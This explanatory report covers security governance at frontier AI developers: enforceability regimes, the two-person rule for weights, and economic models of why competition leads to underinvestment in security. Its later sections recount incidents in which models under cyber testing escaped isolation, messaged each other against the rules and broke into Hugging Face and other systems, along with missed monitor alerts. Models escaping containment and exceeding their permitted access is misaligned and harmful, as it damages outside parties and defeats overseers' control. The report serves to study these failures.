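# Capability and Enforceable Security Management in AI Development

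## What security management is and what makes it enforceable

Security management is the routine by which a company identifies what it must protect, assigns responsibility, applies safeguards, checks them and responds to failures. Hospitals, power companies and nuclear plants have such routines, and US law requires them to. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have them too. The most closely watched are the frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build models at or near the highest current capability. They need to protect their models, code, infrastructure and test environments against theft, tampering and misuse, and to keep models under test from reaching outside systems. A security requirement is enforceable if someone outside the company can verify it and if a breach has consequences.

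Critics of these developers claim that the companies invest in capability first, and that nobody outside can compel most of their security practices. The two claims need different evidence. Testing the first requires information about budgets, staffing and release dates, which companies mostly keep private, so the public has to rely on testimony. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, cites former employees who described a lax approach to safety and security. It also notes that developers have commercial reasons to protect their intellectual property and plenty of money to do so.

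Outsiders' power to compel developers is easier to assess, because promises and laws are mostly public. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which safeguards it will apply when its models reach given capabilities. The report found that most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law. One is the European Union, where the European Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls date from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

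### Capability, safety and security

Capability is what a model can do, as measured by tests or real work. Safety and security both concern what can go wrong, and researchers have never quite agreed on the border between them. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by what needs protecting. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Security work protects the system itself from adversaries who want to steal, corrupt or exploit it.

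Past data give engineers a fair idea of how often accidents will happen, but an attacker looks for a weak spot and then uses it every time. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that would occur by chance once in a million runs may occur every time if an attacker controls what leads to it. Security engineers therefore tend to plan for the worst case.

A security failure can easily become a safety failure. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter inputs and outputs. But anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, has the model. The thief can run it on other machines without the filters and can try to train the refusals away.

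Safety testing can also weaken security. Evaluators do better work with deep access to a model, including a version without its usual refusals, but every extra person with that access is another possible source of leaks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary rulebook that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree in a single clause to give evaluators adequate access and to take account of the risk this creates for the model's security.

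Safety and security largely overlap when the model itself is the adversary. Before release, developers try out a model in a test environment, a set of isolated computers. Suppose the task is to break into a practice network, and the model finds a flaw in the isolation and reaches a machine on the open internet. That is a safety failure, because the system has affected the outside world, and also a security failure, because something has crossed a boundary that the company meant to hold. Qi and colleagues' scheme does not really fit this case, because its adversary is a malicious outsider. The Commission's Code fits better. Its list of insider threats includes theft and sabotage "carried out by models", and its remedy for a model that might copy itself out is a sandbox, a sealed-off space in which the model's code runs. If a model can search for gaps, its test environment needs the worst-case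 design that engineers would use against a human intruder, because the model could find a gap that random errors would almost never hit.

### What a developer has to protect

Model weights come first on most lists of what an AI developer should protect. RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work, because a thief who copies them gets the results of the organisation's spending on data, computing and research. They are at least easy to identify, since they are a set of large files in known places.

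Research secrets are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to attack the techniques and design know-how that make models better. This knowledge is in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which the company limits where a complete idea is kept and who needs to know it. Against the most capable states, this could mean isolated facilities and limits on travel and remote work, which would be hard on researchers who are used to talking freely.

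The infrastructure for training, which includes data centres, software and the training data, needs protection against tampering as well as theft. An attacker who adds poisoned examples to the data can make the finished model misbehave. Test environments need to keep intruders out and the models being tested contained. Models that the company uses internally, often before their public release, need the same protection because they may work inside the company's own code and systems with fewer restrictions than customers' versions. User data also needs protection, including the questions and files that customers send and any personal information that a model has absorbed in training, which attackers can sometimes extract by querying the model.

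### The management cycle

Security management starts with a risk assessment, which considers who might attack which asset, how they might do it, and how bad the damage would be. Under the UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, developers analyse threats, including AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, and review the analysis regularly.

Each risk then needs an owner, a person who answers for it. Under a measure in the Commission's Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists alongside the policies of individual companies, signatories assign and document responsibility for oversight, ownership, support, monitoring and assurance at every level of the organisation. Oversight needs to be separate from ownership because if the manager who must ship a model by a deadline is also the only person who decides whether its safeguards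 are adequate, nobody checks that decision.

As safeguards for unreleased weights, the European Commission lists a registry of every device and location that holds a copy, encryption in storage and transport, an alert when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage, and a review at least every six months of who has access.

The company uses monitoring to check whether its safeguards are working. Anthropic says it limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to move them, and unusual traffic would stand out. When an alarm goes off, an incident response team contains the breach, restores the systems and works out what happened. Its findings should inform the next risk assessment.

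The last step is an outside check. The Code provides for independent validation of security "if internal expertise is inadequate". This provision is weaker than it looks, because a developer with a large security department could read the condition as an exemption, and the developer is best placed to judge its own expertise.

### Standards, audits, certificates and accreditation

A standard is a published set of requirements or agreed good practices. Some standards prescribe exactly what a company must do. The payment-card industry's standard requires specific controls on network access and a precise map of where card data flow. Others set an outcome and let the company choose how to reach it, as the US rules for high-risk chemical plants did with 18 performance standards. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, sets out how an organisation must run a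 process but not what result it must reach.

An audit examines evidence to judge whether claims are true or requirements are met. The auditor may be an employee, a hired firm or a government inspector. A certification is an outside body's written statement that an organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is official recognition that the certifying body is competent to certify. A self-attestation is a company's signed declaration about itself, and is weaker than any of these.

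A certificate is only as reliable as the examination behind it. Mitch and colleagues report a case in which payment-card scanning tools failed to detect known vulnerabilities consistently, so some businesses received certificates despite serious weaknesses. A certificate also compels businesses to act only when something valuable depends on it, such as permission to sell cloud services to US federal agencies.

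### Four elements of a working regime

Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes to find out what makes compulsion work. The regimes cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards and government contractors. All seven had four elements in some form: institutional capacity, security requirements, verification and enforcement. Where one element was weak, the regime was less effective at getting companies to comply. Mitch and colleagues also sketched regimes of this kind for AI developers.

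Institutional capacity means having a body with the legal authority, expertise and staff to do the job. The industry group that oversees the North American grid spent years without the power to enforce its standards, and some companies did not fully follow them. The group pressed for legislation, and in 2005 Congress gave it the power to impose penalties. The US office that protects health records had legal power but too few staff. Its investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, falling to 60 investigators at one point, while the rules covered more than a million organisations.

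Security requirements are written expectations for judging a company. They can become outdated. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found that the guidance no longer applied to them.

Verification means checking whether companies meet the requirements. The US Department of Defense at first let its contractors assess their own compliance. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and poor protection of sensitive government information. The department now requires independent assessments of many contractors.

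Enforcement covers fines, the loss of a licence or contract, and publicity. Regulators in these sectors use penalties sparingly and usually begin with a plan and a deadline for repairs, but the threat of penalties still has to be real. A nuclear operator cannot run a plant without a licence, whereas a firm that does little government work can leave a contractor regime.

Public data on how secure these companies actually were is scarce, so the researchers could not say which regime produced the best security. The four elements are therefore a test of whether companies will follow the rules, while whether the rules stop attackers depends on what they require.

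### The two-person rule, as a promise and as a requirement

The rule that two people must approve any copying of weights illustrates the difference. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends the general principle for security-critical tasks to reduce both malice and carelessness. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* explains how the principle works for access to critical systems. Nobody has standing access. Anyone who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time.

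Anthropic has also promised to apply the rule to its own weights. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists multi-party authorisation among the safeguards it planned in October 2024, under the label "non-binding descriptions". In May 2025 it announced that two-party authorisation was in place, as one of more than 100 controls. There is no particular reason to doubt this. But as a promise alone, the rule has only one of the four elements, a reasonably clear requirement, and Anthropic can rewrite it. Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had narrowed the relevant security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, although insiders are a large part of the reason for having a second approver. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, the fifth version in less than five months. Anthropic does publish its revisions, so outsiders can at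 least see when the promise changes.

If a government wanted to make the rule binding, which Anthropic has suggested may in time be appropriate for measures of this kind, it would first have to define the rule precisely. The text would need to specify whether "copying" includes automatically loading weights onto the servers that answer customers, whether a subordinate who is not free to refuse can approve a manager's request, and whether an AI agent can count as one of the two people. If the text requires only "appropriate access controls", a developer can answer all of these questions in its own favour and still comply.

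Without an institution to enforce it, even a precise rule would be like the old grid standards, which careful companies followed and others did not. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator would need only a few inspectors who understand how weights move through a data centre. It would also need legal authority to look at the records.

Verification would require testing the controls as well as reading the company's policy. An auditor could sample the registry of copies and check that each copy has two approvals timestamped before it was made. The auditor could also ask an employee to attempt a copy with only one approval and see whether the system refuses. Without such checks, the regulator has only a signed declaration, and the defence contractors' declarations show that these can be unreliable. Even good checks can't establish whether the second person read the request, since the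 log records only that they clicked "approve".

Suppose the auditor finds a dozen copies with only one approval. If the company faces no consequences, a team in a hurry learns that it can skip the second approval. A workable response might be to give the company 30 days to close the gap, then impose fines, then suspend training or release until it complies.

The EU has parts of this. The Commission has legal powers over developers, and its Code provides for the registry, the copying alert and the six-monthly review of access. The Code's security appendix does not include approval by two people.

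## Why competition leads AI developers to underinvest in security

A developer could require two approvals for every copy of its model weights without waiting for a regulator. Whether it does so depends on the rule's benefits and drawbacks for the company. Four things encourage developers to underinvest in security: outsiders bear much of the damage from a breach, rivals gain when one company slows down, customers cannot see good security, and strict controls slow daily research. Underinvestment here means less security than would be best for everyone affected, including the company. A company can underinvest in this sense while spending a great deal on security and judging its own interests correctly.

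### Damage that falls on outsiders

A negative externality is a harm that falls on people other than the one who causes it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car recall over faulty brakes, which could have injured pedestrians as well as the car's buyers. Weak security at an AI developer can also harm outsiders. If a thief copies a model and uses it to attack a hospital's computers, the developer may lose some business, but the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm.

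The best-known model of how much a company should spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It describes a set of information by three numbers: the loss if a breach occurs, the probability that someone attacks, and the vulnerability *v*, which is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds no protection. Multiplying the first two gives *L*, so the expected loss before any new spending is *vL*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the chance of a successful attack from *v* to *S(z, v)*. Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and no finite sum makes the information perfectly safe. The company chooses the *z* that minimises its total cost:

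*z + S(z, v) × L*

A firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending level *z* is never more than about 37 percent (1/*e*) of the expected loss, and usually much less. Mathematicians later extended the result to many other functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a restatement of the model.

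In one of the two families, the best level of spending rises with vulnerability and then falls, because very exposed information costs too much to protect. A company that expects a determined foreign intelligence service to steal its model weights no matter what the company does could therefore sensibly spend heavily on defending against criminals and almost nothing extra on defending against the state.

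In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended the model to include externalities, counting outsiders' losses as well as the company's own. The amount society would want the company to spend is then higher than the amount that is best for the company, by at most 37 percent of the outsiders' expected loss. Mitch and colleagues cite this paper on underinvestment in competitive markets.

Suppose, as an invented example, that spending *z* million dollars on security cuts an expected loss from *E* million dollars to *E*/(0.1*z* + 1) million. Spending plus the remaining expected loss is lowest when *z* = 10(√(0.1*E*) − 1). A company that counts only its own expected loss of $100 million will spend about $22 million. If the expected loss to society, including the company, is $1 billion, the best amount to spend is $90 million.

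| Security spending ($ million) | Company's remaining expected loss | Company's total cost | Society's remaining expected loss | Society's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 22 | 31 | 53 | 313 | 335 |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 190 |

Raising security spending from $22 million to $90 million would save society about $145 million. But it would leave the company $47 million worse off, and no better off than if it had spent nothing on security. Better information about its own risks wouldn't persuade the company to spend more. It would spend the $90 million if it had to pay for all the damage, because its own expected loss would then be $1 billion.

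The example shows the direction of the gap but little about its size. Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assumed a company that cares only about average outcomes, whereas most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe. They also assumed that all decisions happen at once, so their model leaves out any advantage from reaching the market first.

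### Rivals who may skip the cost

The advantage of finishing first is central to the argument of Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper. When several companies are building similar systems, one can get ahead by shifting spending from safety and security to speed. The others then have a reason to do the same, even if they would all have preferred a slower, more careful race.

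A game with two companies and invented payoffs illustrates the problem. Each company either pays to secure its models properly or doesn't. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

| | B secures | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A secures** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B invests in security, developer A gets 4 points by skipping security and 3 by investing in it. If B skips security, A gets 2 points by skipping it and 1 by investing. A does one point better by skipping in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore skip security and get 2 points each, although each would have received 3 if both had invested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even without counting the harm to the public.

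Suppose a regulator catches a company skipping security with probability *p* and fines it *F*, so skipping costs *pF* on average. A company's payoff from skipping becomes 4 − *pF* if its rival secures and 2 − *pF* if its rival skips. Its payoff from securing is still 3 and 1 in the same two cases. The fine therefore makes securing the better choice only if *pF* is greater than 1.

With a fine of 5 and a one-in-ten chance of detection, *pF* is 0.5 and both companies still skip. Raising the chance of detection to three in ten brings *pF* to 1.5, and both choose to secure. Tripling the fine would have the same effect, so verification matters as much as the size of the penalty. But a company can't pay more than it has, so even an enormous fine may not be enough if inspectors can see almost nothing. When the US Department of Defense let contractors assess their own compliance, *p* was presumably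 low whatever the penalties in the contract.

Trust between the companies would not make securing the better choice in this game. If A thinks B will secure with probability *q*, A expects 1 + 2*q* points from securing and 2 + 2*q* from skipping, so securing loses it a point even if it trusts B completely.

Suppose that a company that skips security while the other secures gets only 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers punish it. Trust now matters, because A does better by securing if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Askell and colleagues call this lower payoff "low advantage", one of five factors that they say make cooperation more likely. Another is high trust, which means a higher *q*. The other three also correspond to numbers in the table: a larger reward when both companies secure (shared upside), a smaller penalty for the company that secures alone (low exposure),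 and a worse result when both skip (shared downside).

The paper recommends four ways to strengthen these factors. Companies and others can correct mistaken beliefs about how far developers' interests conflict, do joint research on common safety and security problems, open more of AI development to oversight, and reward or penalise companies according to their standards. Opening development gradually may work better than all at once, because neither side then risks much at any one step.

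Competitors have sometimes cooperated on security without a government telling them to. Mitch and colleagues describe how the payment-card industry wrote its own standard after widespread fraud. Its members depended on one another because one careless merchant could weaken the whole system. AI developers depend less on one another. If someone steals one company's weights, its rivals' models keep working, and the rivals may even gain customers. The theft could still hurt all of them if it led to strict regulation.

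Askell and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. It requires at least a moderate advantage from being first, and in many industries latecomers do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Modeling competition as a game played once is probably too pessimistic, because real companies interact repeatedly and can build trust and retaliate against those that cheat. The game also allows only two choices, whereas companies can invest a bit more or a bit less, and some may fall short without meaning to.

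Drug companies gain from speed too, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. The paper attributes this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. The game therefore describes an industry where those pressures are weak. AI developers do seem to watch one another in this way. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety policies, has collected passages from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that make some safeguards depend on what competitors do.

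### Security that buyers cannot see

Markets can reward safety when buyers can recognise it, because people who prefer a safer product will pay more for it and a company with a bad record loses sales. A customer can test how well a model writes code in an afternoon, but has almost no way to find out whether an intruder could copy its weights. Askell and colleagues compare AI customers to airline passengers, who can't inspect the aircraft's software.

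Experts have trouble measuring security too. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the field had not settled what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure. Gary McGraw, cofounder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told the magazine that current benchmarks mostly test how well AI systems perform security tasks. A model could therefore score very well at finding flaws in other people's software even if its developer stored its weights carelessly.

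Rivals, like customers, have difficulty judging how secure a company is. AI Lab Watch points out that a company cannot simply choose to demonstrate its level of security, so its competitors will reasonably worry that it is skimping on security. In the game, this lowers both *q*, the trust between companies, and *p*, the chance of catching a skipper. Publishing a detailed account of the company's defences is not a solution, because it would also help attackers.

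Security failures can also stay hidden, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Brundage notes in *Why Security Comes First* (January 2025) that a company with lax security may never discover a theft, and that if it does, the public may not hear of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because the public record would look much the same if thefts had gone unnoticed or unannounced.

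Studies of other industries suggest that competition's effect on security depends on how visible security is to customers. In *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012) examined about 200 data breaches that US hospitals reported between 2006 and 2011, and found that hospitals in more competitive markets protected patient data less well. They propose that these hospitals moved money towards things that patients notice. The study compares different local markets, so other differences between them could account for part of the result.

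Software companies seem to behave differently when a flaw is public. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that vendors whose products shared a flaw repaired it faster when they faced more competition. A likely reason is that customers can see when a rival has issued a patch and their own supplier hasn't. Protecting model weights is closer to the hospital case, since outsiders see neither the safeguards nor most of the failures.

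### Controls that slow research every day

Security costs money, but a frontier developer may care more about the time it takes. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (March 2025), describes how security measures can slow a company's work. Limiting direct access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute. If the company also divides up its research secrets, fewer people look at each problem and may take longer to solve it. Employees already complain about having to use a company phone, and would object much more to a ban on electronics in the office.

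Brundage thought that a measure that slowed research by half, or drove researchers to a competitor, would be untenable for a company acting alone. Most measures have much smaller effects, but introducing all of them at once would be very disruptive, so companies add them gradually and stop at the level of disruption they think they can tolerate.

Even a small slowdown adds up. Suppose a set of controls slows research by 10 percent. After a year the company is more than five weeks behind where it would have been, and after two and a half years it is three months behind. In March 2025 Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. Controls that most employees would consider fairly mild could eliminate a lead of that size.

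The benefits are much harder to notice. A manager sees the delay every week, while a serious breach may come years later, or never. If the controls work, nothing happens, and it's easy to conclude that they were unnecessary. A company could therefore reject a control that was worth having for the company itself, even ignoring any benefit to others. The Gordon-Loeb model leaves out this mistake because it assumes that companies weigh these costs correctly.

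*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post, predicts that security strong enough to keep out states would greatly slow safety research as well as capabilities research. Safety researchers who need to look inside a model also have to get through its access controls. Some of the people most worried about AI may therefore have good reasons to resist particular security measures.

Work on the strongest protection also has to start long before it is needed. RAND's scale of security for model weights runs from SL1, meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the most capable states. AI Lab Watch, relying on conversations with security specialists, estimates that reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. A company that waits until it has a model that needs SL5 will start too late, but starting early means spending time and money on security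 while rivals spend theirs on better models.

This timing problem is a large part of Brundage's case for putting security first. He argues that AI may speed up later safety research, because much of that research is done in software, but that building secure chips and data centres and arranging security clearances takes real-world time, often more than the gap between model generations. He also argues that security comes first logically, because nobody can govern a technology, or insist on careful use of it, without knowing who has copies. He concludes that companies should strengthen security together, under pressure from governments and the public, so that no company falls behind by moving first.

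The point about physical construction is the more persuasive of the two. A perfectly guarded model can still cause harm through its developer's mistakes, so control over copies does not settle whether the next dollar should go to safety or security. Brundage himself wanted companies to work on both at the same time.

His March essay also explains how to make strong security less burdensome. He would concentrate on protecting the weights, because they are very large files and few people need direct access to them. He would give up on protecting most research ideas from the best-resourced attackers. Governments and philanthropists could pay for shared work on secure hardware and publish designs that every developer could use. If this reduced the delay from good security, a company would gain less by skipping security, and the two-company game would become easier to solve.

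### The case that market incentives suffice

Mitch and colleagues set out a serious argument that developers will protect themselves without being forced to, before giving their reasons for doubting it. Leading developers have valuable intellectual property, the money to protect it, expert staff, reputations to lose and published security commitments. The commercial motive is very strong. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk on protecting frontier models, bases a similar case on investors' enormous valuations of companies such as OpenAI.

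Customers also press developers to invest in security. A bank or law firm that sends confidential files to a model wants evidence that the supplier will keep them safe, and may switch suppliers if it doesn't get it. Developers also employ people who care how their products affect the world. Askell and colleagues assume for the sake of analysis that companies seek only profit, but say they don't find this plausible.

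Economic theory gives some support to the argument that markets encourage investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies, and a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice costs its agency money. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes sales from the others. In general, the competing businesses therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

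The AI model's supplier, however, which is in the position of a frontier developer, may invest too little in safety. It has to bargain with the businesses over its fees, so it gets only part of the benefit from making the model safer. Tsoy's model also covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. It therefore supports relying on the market for faults that customers notice and pay for, which are only some of what a developer has to guard against.

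Liability could fill part of the gap by making companies pay for harm to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers would be unable to pay for the damage they cause. The harder problem is proving who caused it. According to the paper, courts are unlikely under current rules to hold developers liable for various harms that arise when many AI systems interact. People harmed by an attacker using a stolen model could face similar trouble, because they might have to show which model the attacker used, that it was stolen in a particular breach, and that better security would have prevented the breach.

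Market incentives work best against threats that hurt the developer directly, such as a rival stealing a new training method, a criminal gang locking its computers for ransom, or a hacker publishing customers' conversations. The developer would lose sales, money or contracts, and would often find out quickly, so a well-run developer may need little outside pressure to guard against these threats.

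Developers have only a partial commercial incentive to prevent theft by a foreign state. A developer loses business if the state gives the model weights to a competitor, but may lose very little if an intelligence service keeps them for spying or cyberattacks. Other people then face a model whose safeguards the thief can remove. A developer's wealth and skill also offer less protection against states than against criminals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have, and that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers promise to protect their weights from criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

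A model's commercial value also falls faster than its potential for harm. Once a developer has released a better model, it has less to lose if someone steals the old one, but the old weights may be just as useful to a criminal as they were a year earlier.

Customers' demands have a similar limit. A bank's first concern is its own files. If someone copies the model's weights but leaves those files alone, the bank's service continues and it may have no reason to complain. It may also have no reason to complain if a model under test gets out of its isolated environment and damages a stranger's computer. The stranger bears the loss, but has no contract with the developer and so could not have asked for better security beforehand.

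## Release schedules and security decisions inside AI companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when the models got out of their isolated test environment and reached the internet. While looking for the answers to the test, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

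The investigations and leaks that followed give an unusually detailed picture of how a frontier developer weighs security against its release dates. The evidence is uneven because some comes from documents, including a long report by OpenAI itself, and some from employees whom reporters did not name.

### The e-mails about monitoring

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards. The New York Times reported the exchange in September 2026, and Business Standard carried the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

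The newspaper's reporters saw the employees' messages, which are good evidence that the warnings existed and of what they were about. The claim that nothing changed rests on the two employees' word. The story includes the executives' answer but not whether they gave it in writing. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, so more of the exchange may become public.

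If the answer was reported accurately, it is the most direct public evidence that a release date outweighed a security concern at a frontier developer. It does not establish that the release date caused the break-in. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch depended on testing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers, played a smaller part. Deadlines may still have contributed if they shaped how OpenAI ran its tests in general and the prototype went through the same system as the products.

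The tests that the executives reportedly hurried were also safety work, because OpenAI runs them to find out how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs before release. The employees complained that these tests were not secure.

### The signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's own technical report, published on 26 August, lists several occasions when its staff noticed a problem or its monitoring tools flagged one before the company connected its models to the attack.

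| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw models exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alerts |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
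| 5 July | After an outage, responders found an administrator-level break-in to a shared internal service | Staff took the service offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The models regained internet access on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. They compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI therefore had about six weeks between the first sign and the break-in, and another six days passed before its own monitoring produced the alert that led to the discovery.

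OpenAI's account is strong evidence of bad management, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. It is weaker evidence about motive, because OpenAI does not connect the advice of 27 June or the quick restart in July with any release date. According to OpenAI, the main problem was that information stayed with the people who first had it. One team had seen the models online in May, but the people who dealt with the outage in July did not know what that meant. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by analysts at the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, also treats the case as a failure of monitoring and governance.

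However, poor communication and a preference for capability are compatible explanations. Someone must have the responsibility and the time to pass on a warning, and a company decides how much staff time to devote to that. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules did not clearly specify this.

The clearest link between the employees' e-mails and the break-in is monitoring during tests, which the employees had complained about. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that read a model's written reasoning and watch its actions for signs of trouble, on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It did not use them on the tests that led to the break-in. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its present monitors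 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI made it with hindsight and after improving the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI was somewhat inconsistent about how much blame to accept. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post the same day it wrote that they "should have". The forum post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* pointed out the difference. OpenAI admitted fault only in the second wording, since the first means just that an earlier response was possible.

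OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings from the investigation, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report on the models' behaviour. Neither was an outside examination of why managers made the decisions they did, which OpenAI said it was still reviewing itself.

### Earlier complaints from inside and outside

A single incident could be bad luck, and the case that it is part of a pattern rests on older complaints, mostly from former OpenAI employees or anonymous sources.

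In November 2026 Reuters reported that staff had been raising concerns about OpenAI's security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The story, which AsiaOne published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), relies on five people familiar with the matter. They said employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store does not contain model weights.

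Both statements could be true, since a company can secure its weights while being careless with its research secrets. The complaint also became somewhat more credible in October, when federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. These are allegations. OpenAI's spokeswoman cited the company's recent actions as evidence that its security programme was working, and said it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states.

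Will DePue, a former researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote under his own name on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. This is his opinion of the whole industry, informed by recent experience inside one company.

Nine current and former OpenAI employees complained publicly in 2024 that the company was putting profits and growth first, the NZ Herald reported. In 2023, a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system and taken details of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or federal law enforcement, according to Newser's *OpenAI kept mum after hacker stole its secrets*. Without a later leak to the press, no public count of security failures would have included the theft.

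Independent security researchers have also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times story, describes two cases. In July the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI a flaw that would have let an attacker read all of its employees' internal messages. OpenAI at first objected to how the researchers had tested it, but its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised computer. Wardle says nobody answered the report until he contacted Stuckey and other people he knew at the company, after which engineers quickly took it up. OpenAI paid the foundation $500.

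OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company takes every report seriously and acts immediately on those from independent researchers. Wardle's experience does not fit that description well. Pusateri also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster.

### Similar incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta lost control of tests. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta said that its testing contractor, Irregular, had wrongly given the model access to the internet, and Anthropic traced three cases to the same mistake by Irregular. Irregular said that it had fixed the problem and was writing new standards for such tests. Google also disclosed an incident, according to a brief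 mention in 杨's summary.

| Developer | What happened | Reported cause | Evidence of earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models broke into Hugging Face and used accounts at other services | Unknown software flaws, weak isolation and missed alerts | Employees' e-mails and OpenAI's own report |
| Anthropic | Models hacked outside companies in three cases | Contractor's configuration error | None reported in these accounts |
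| Meta | A model hacked an outside system | Contractor's configuration error | None reported in these accounts |
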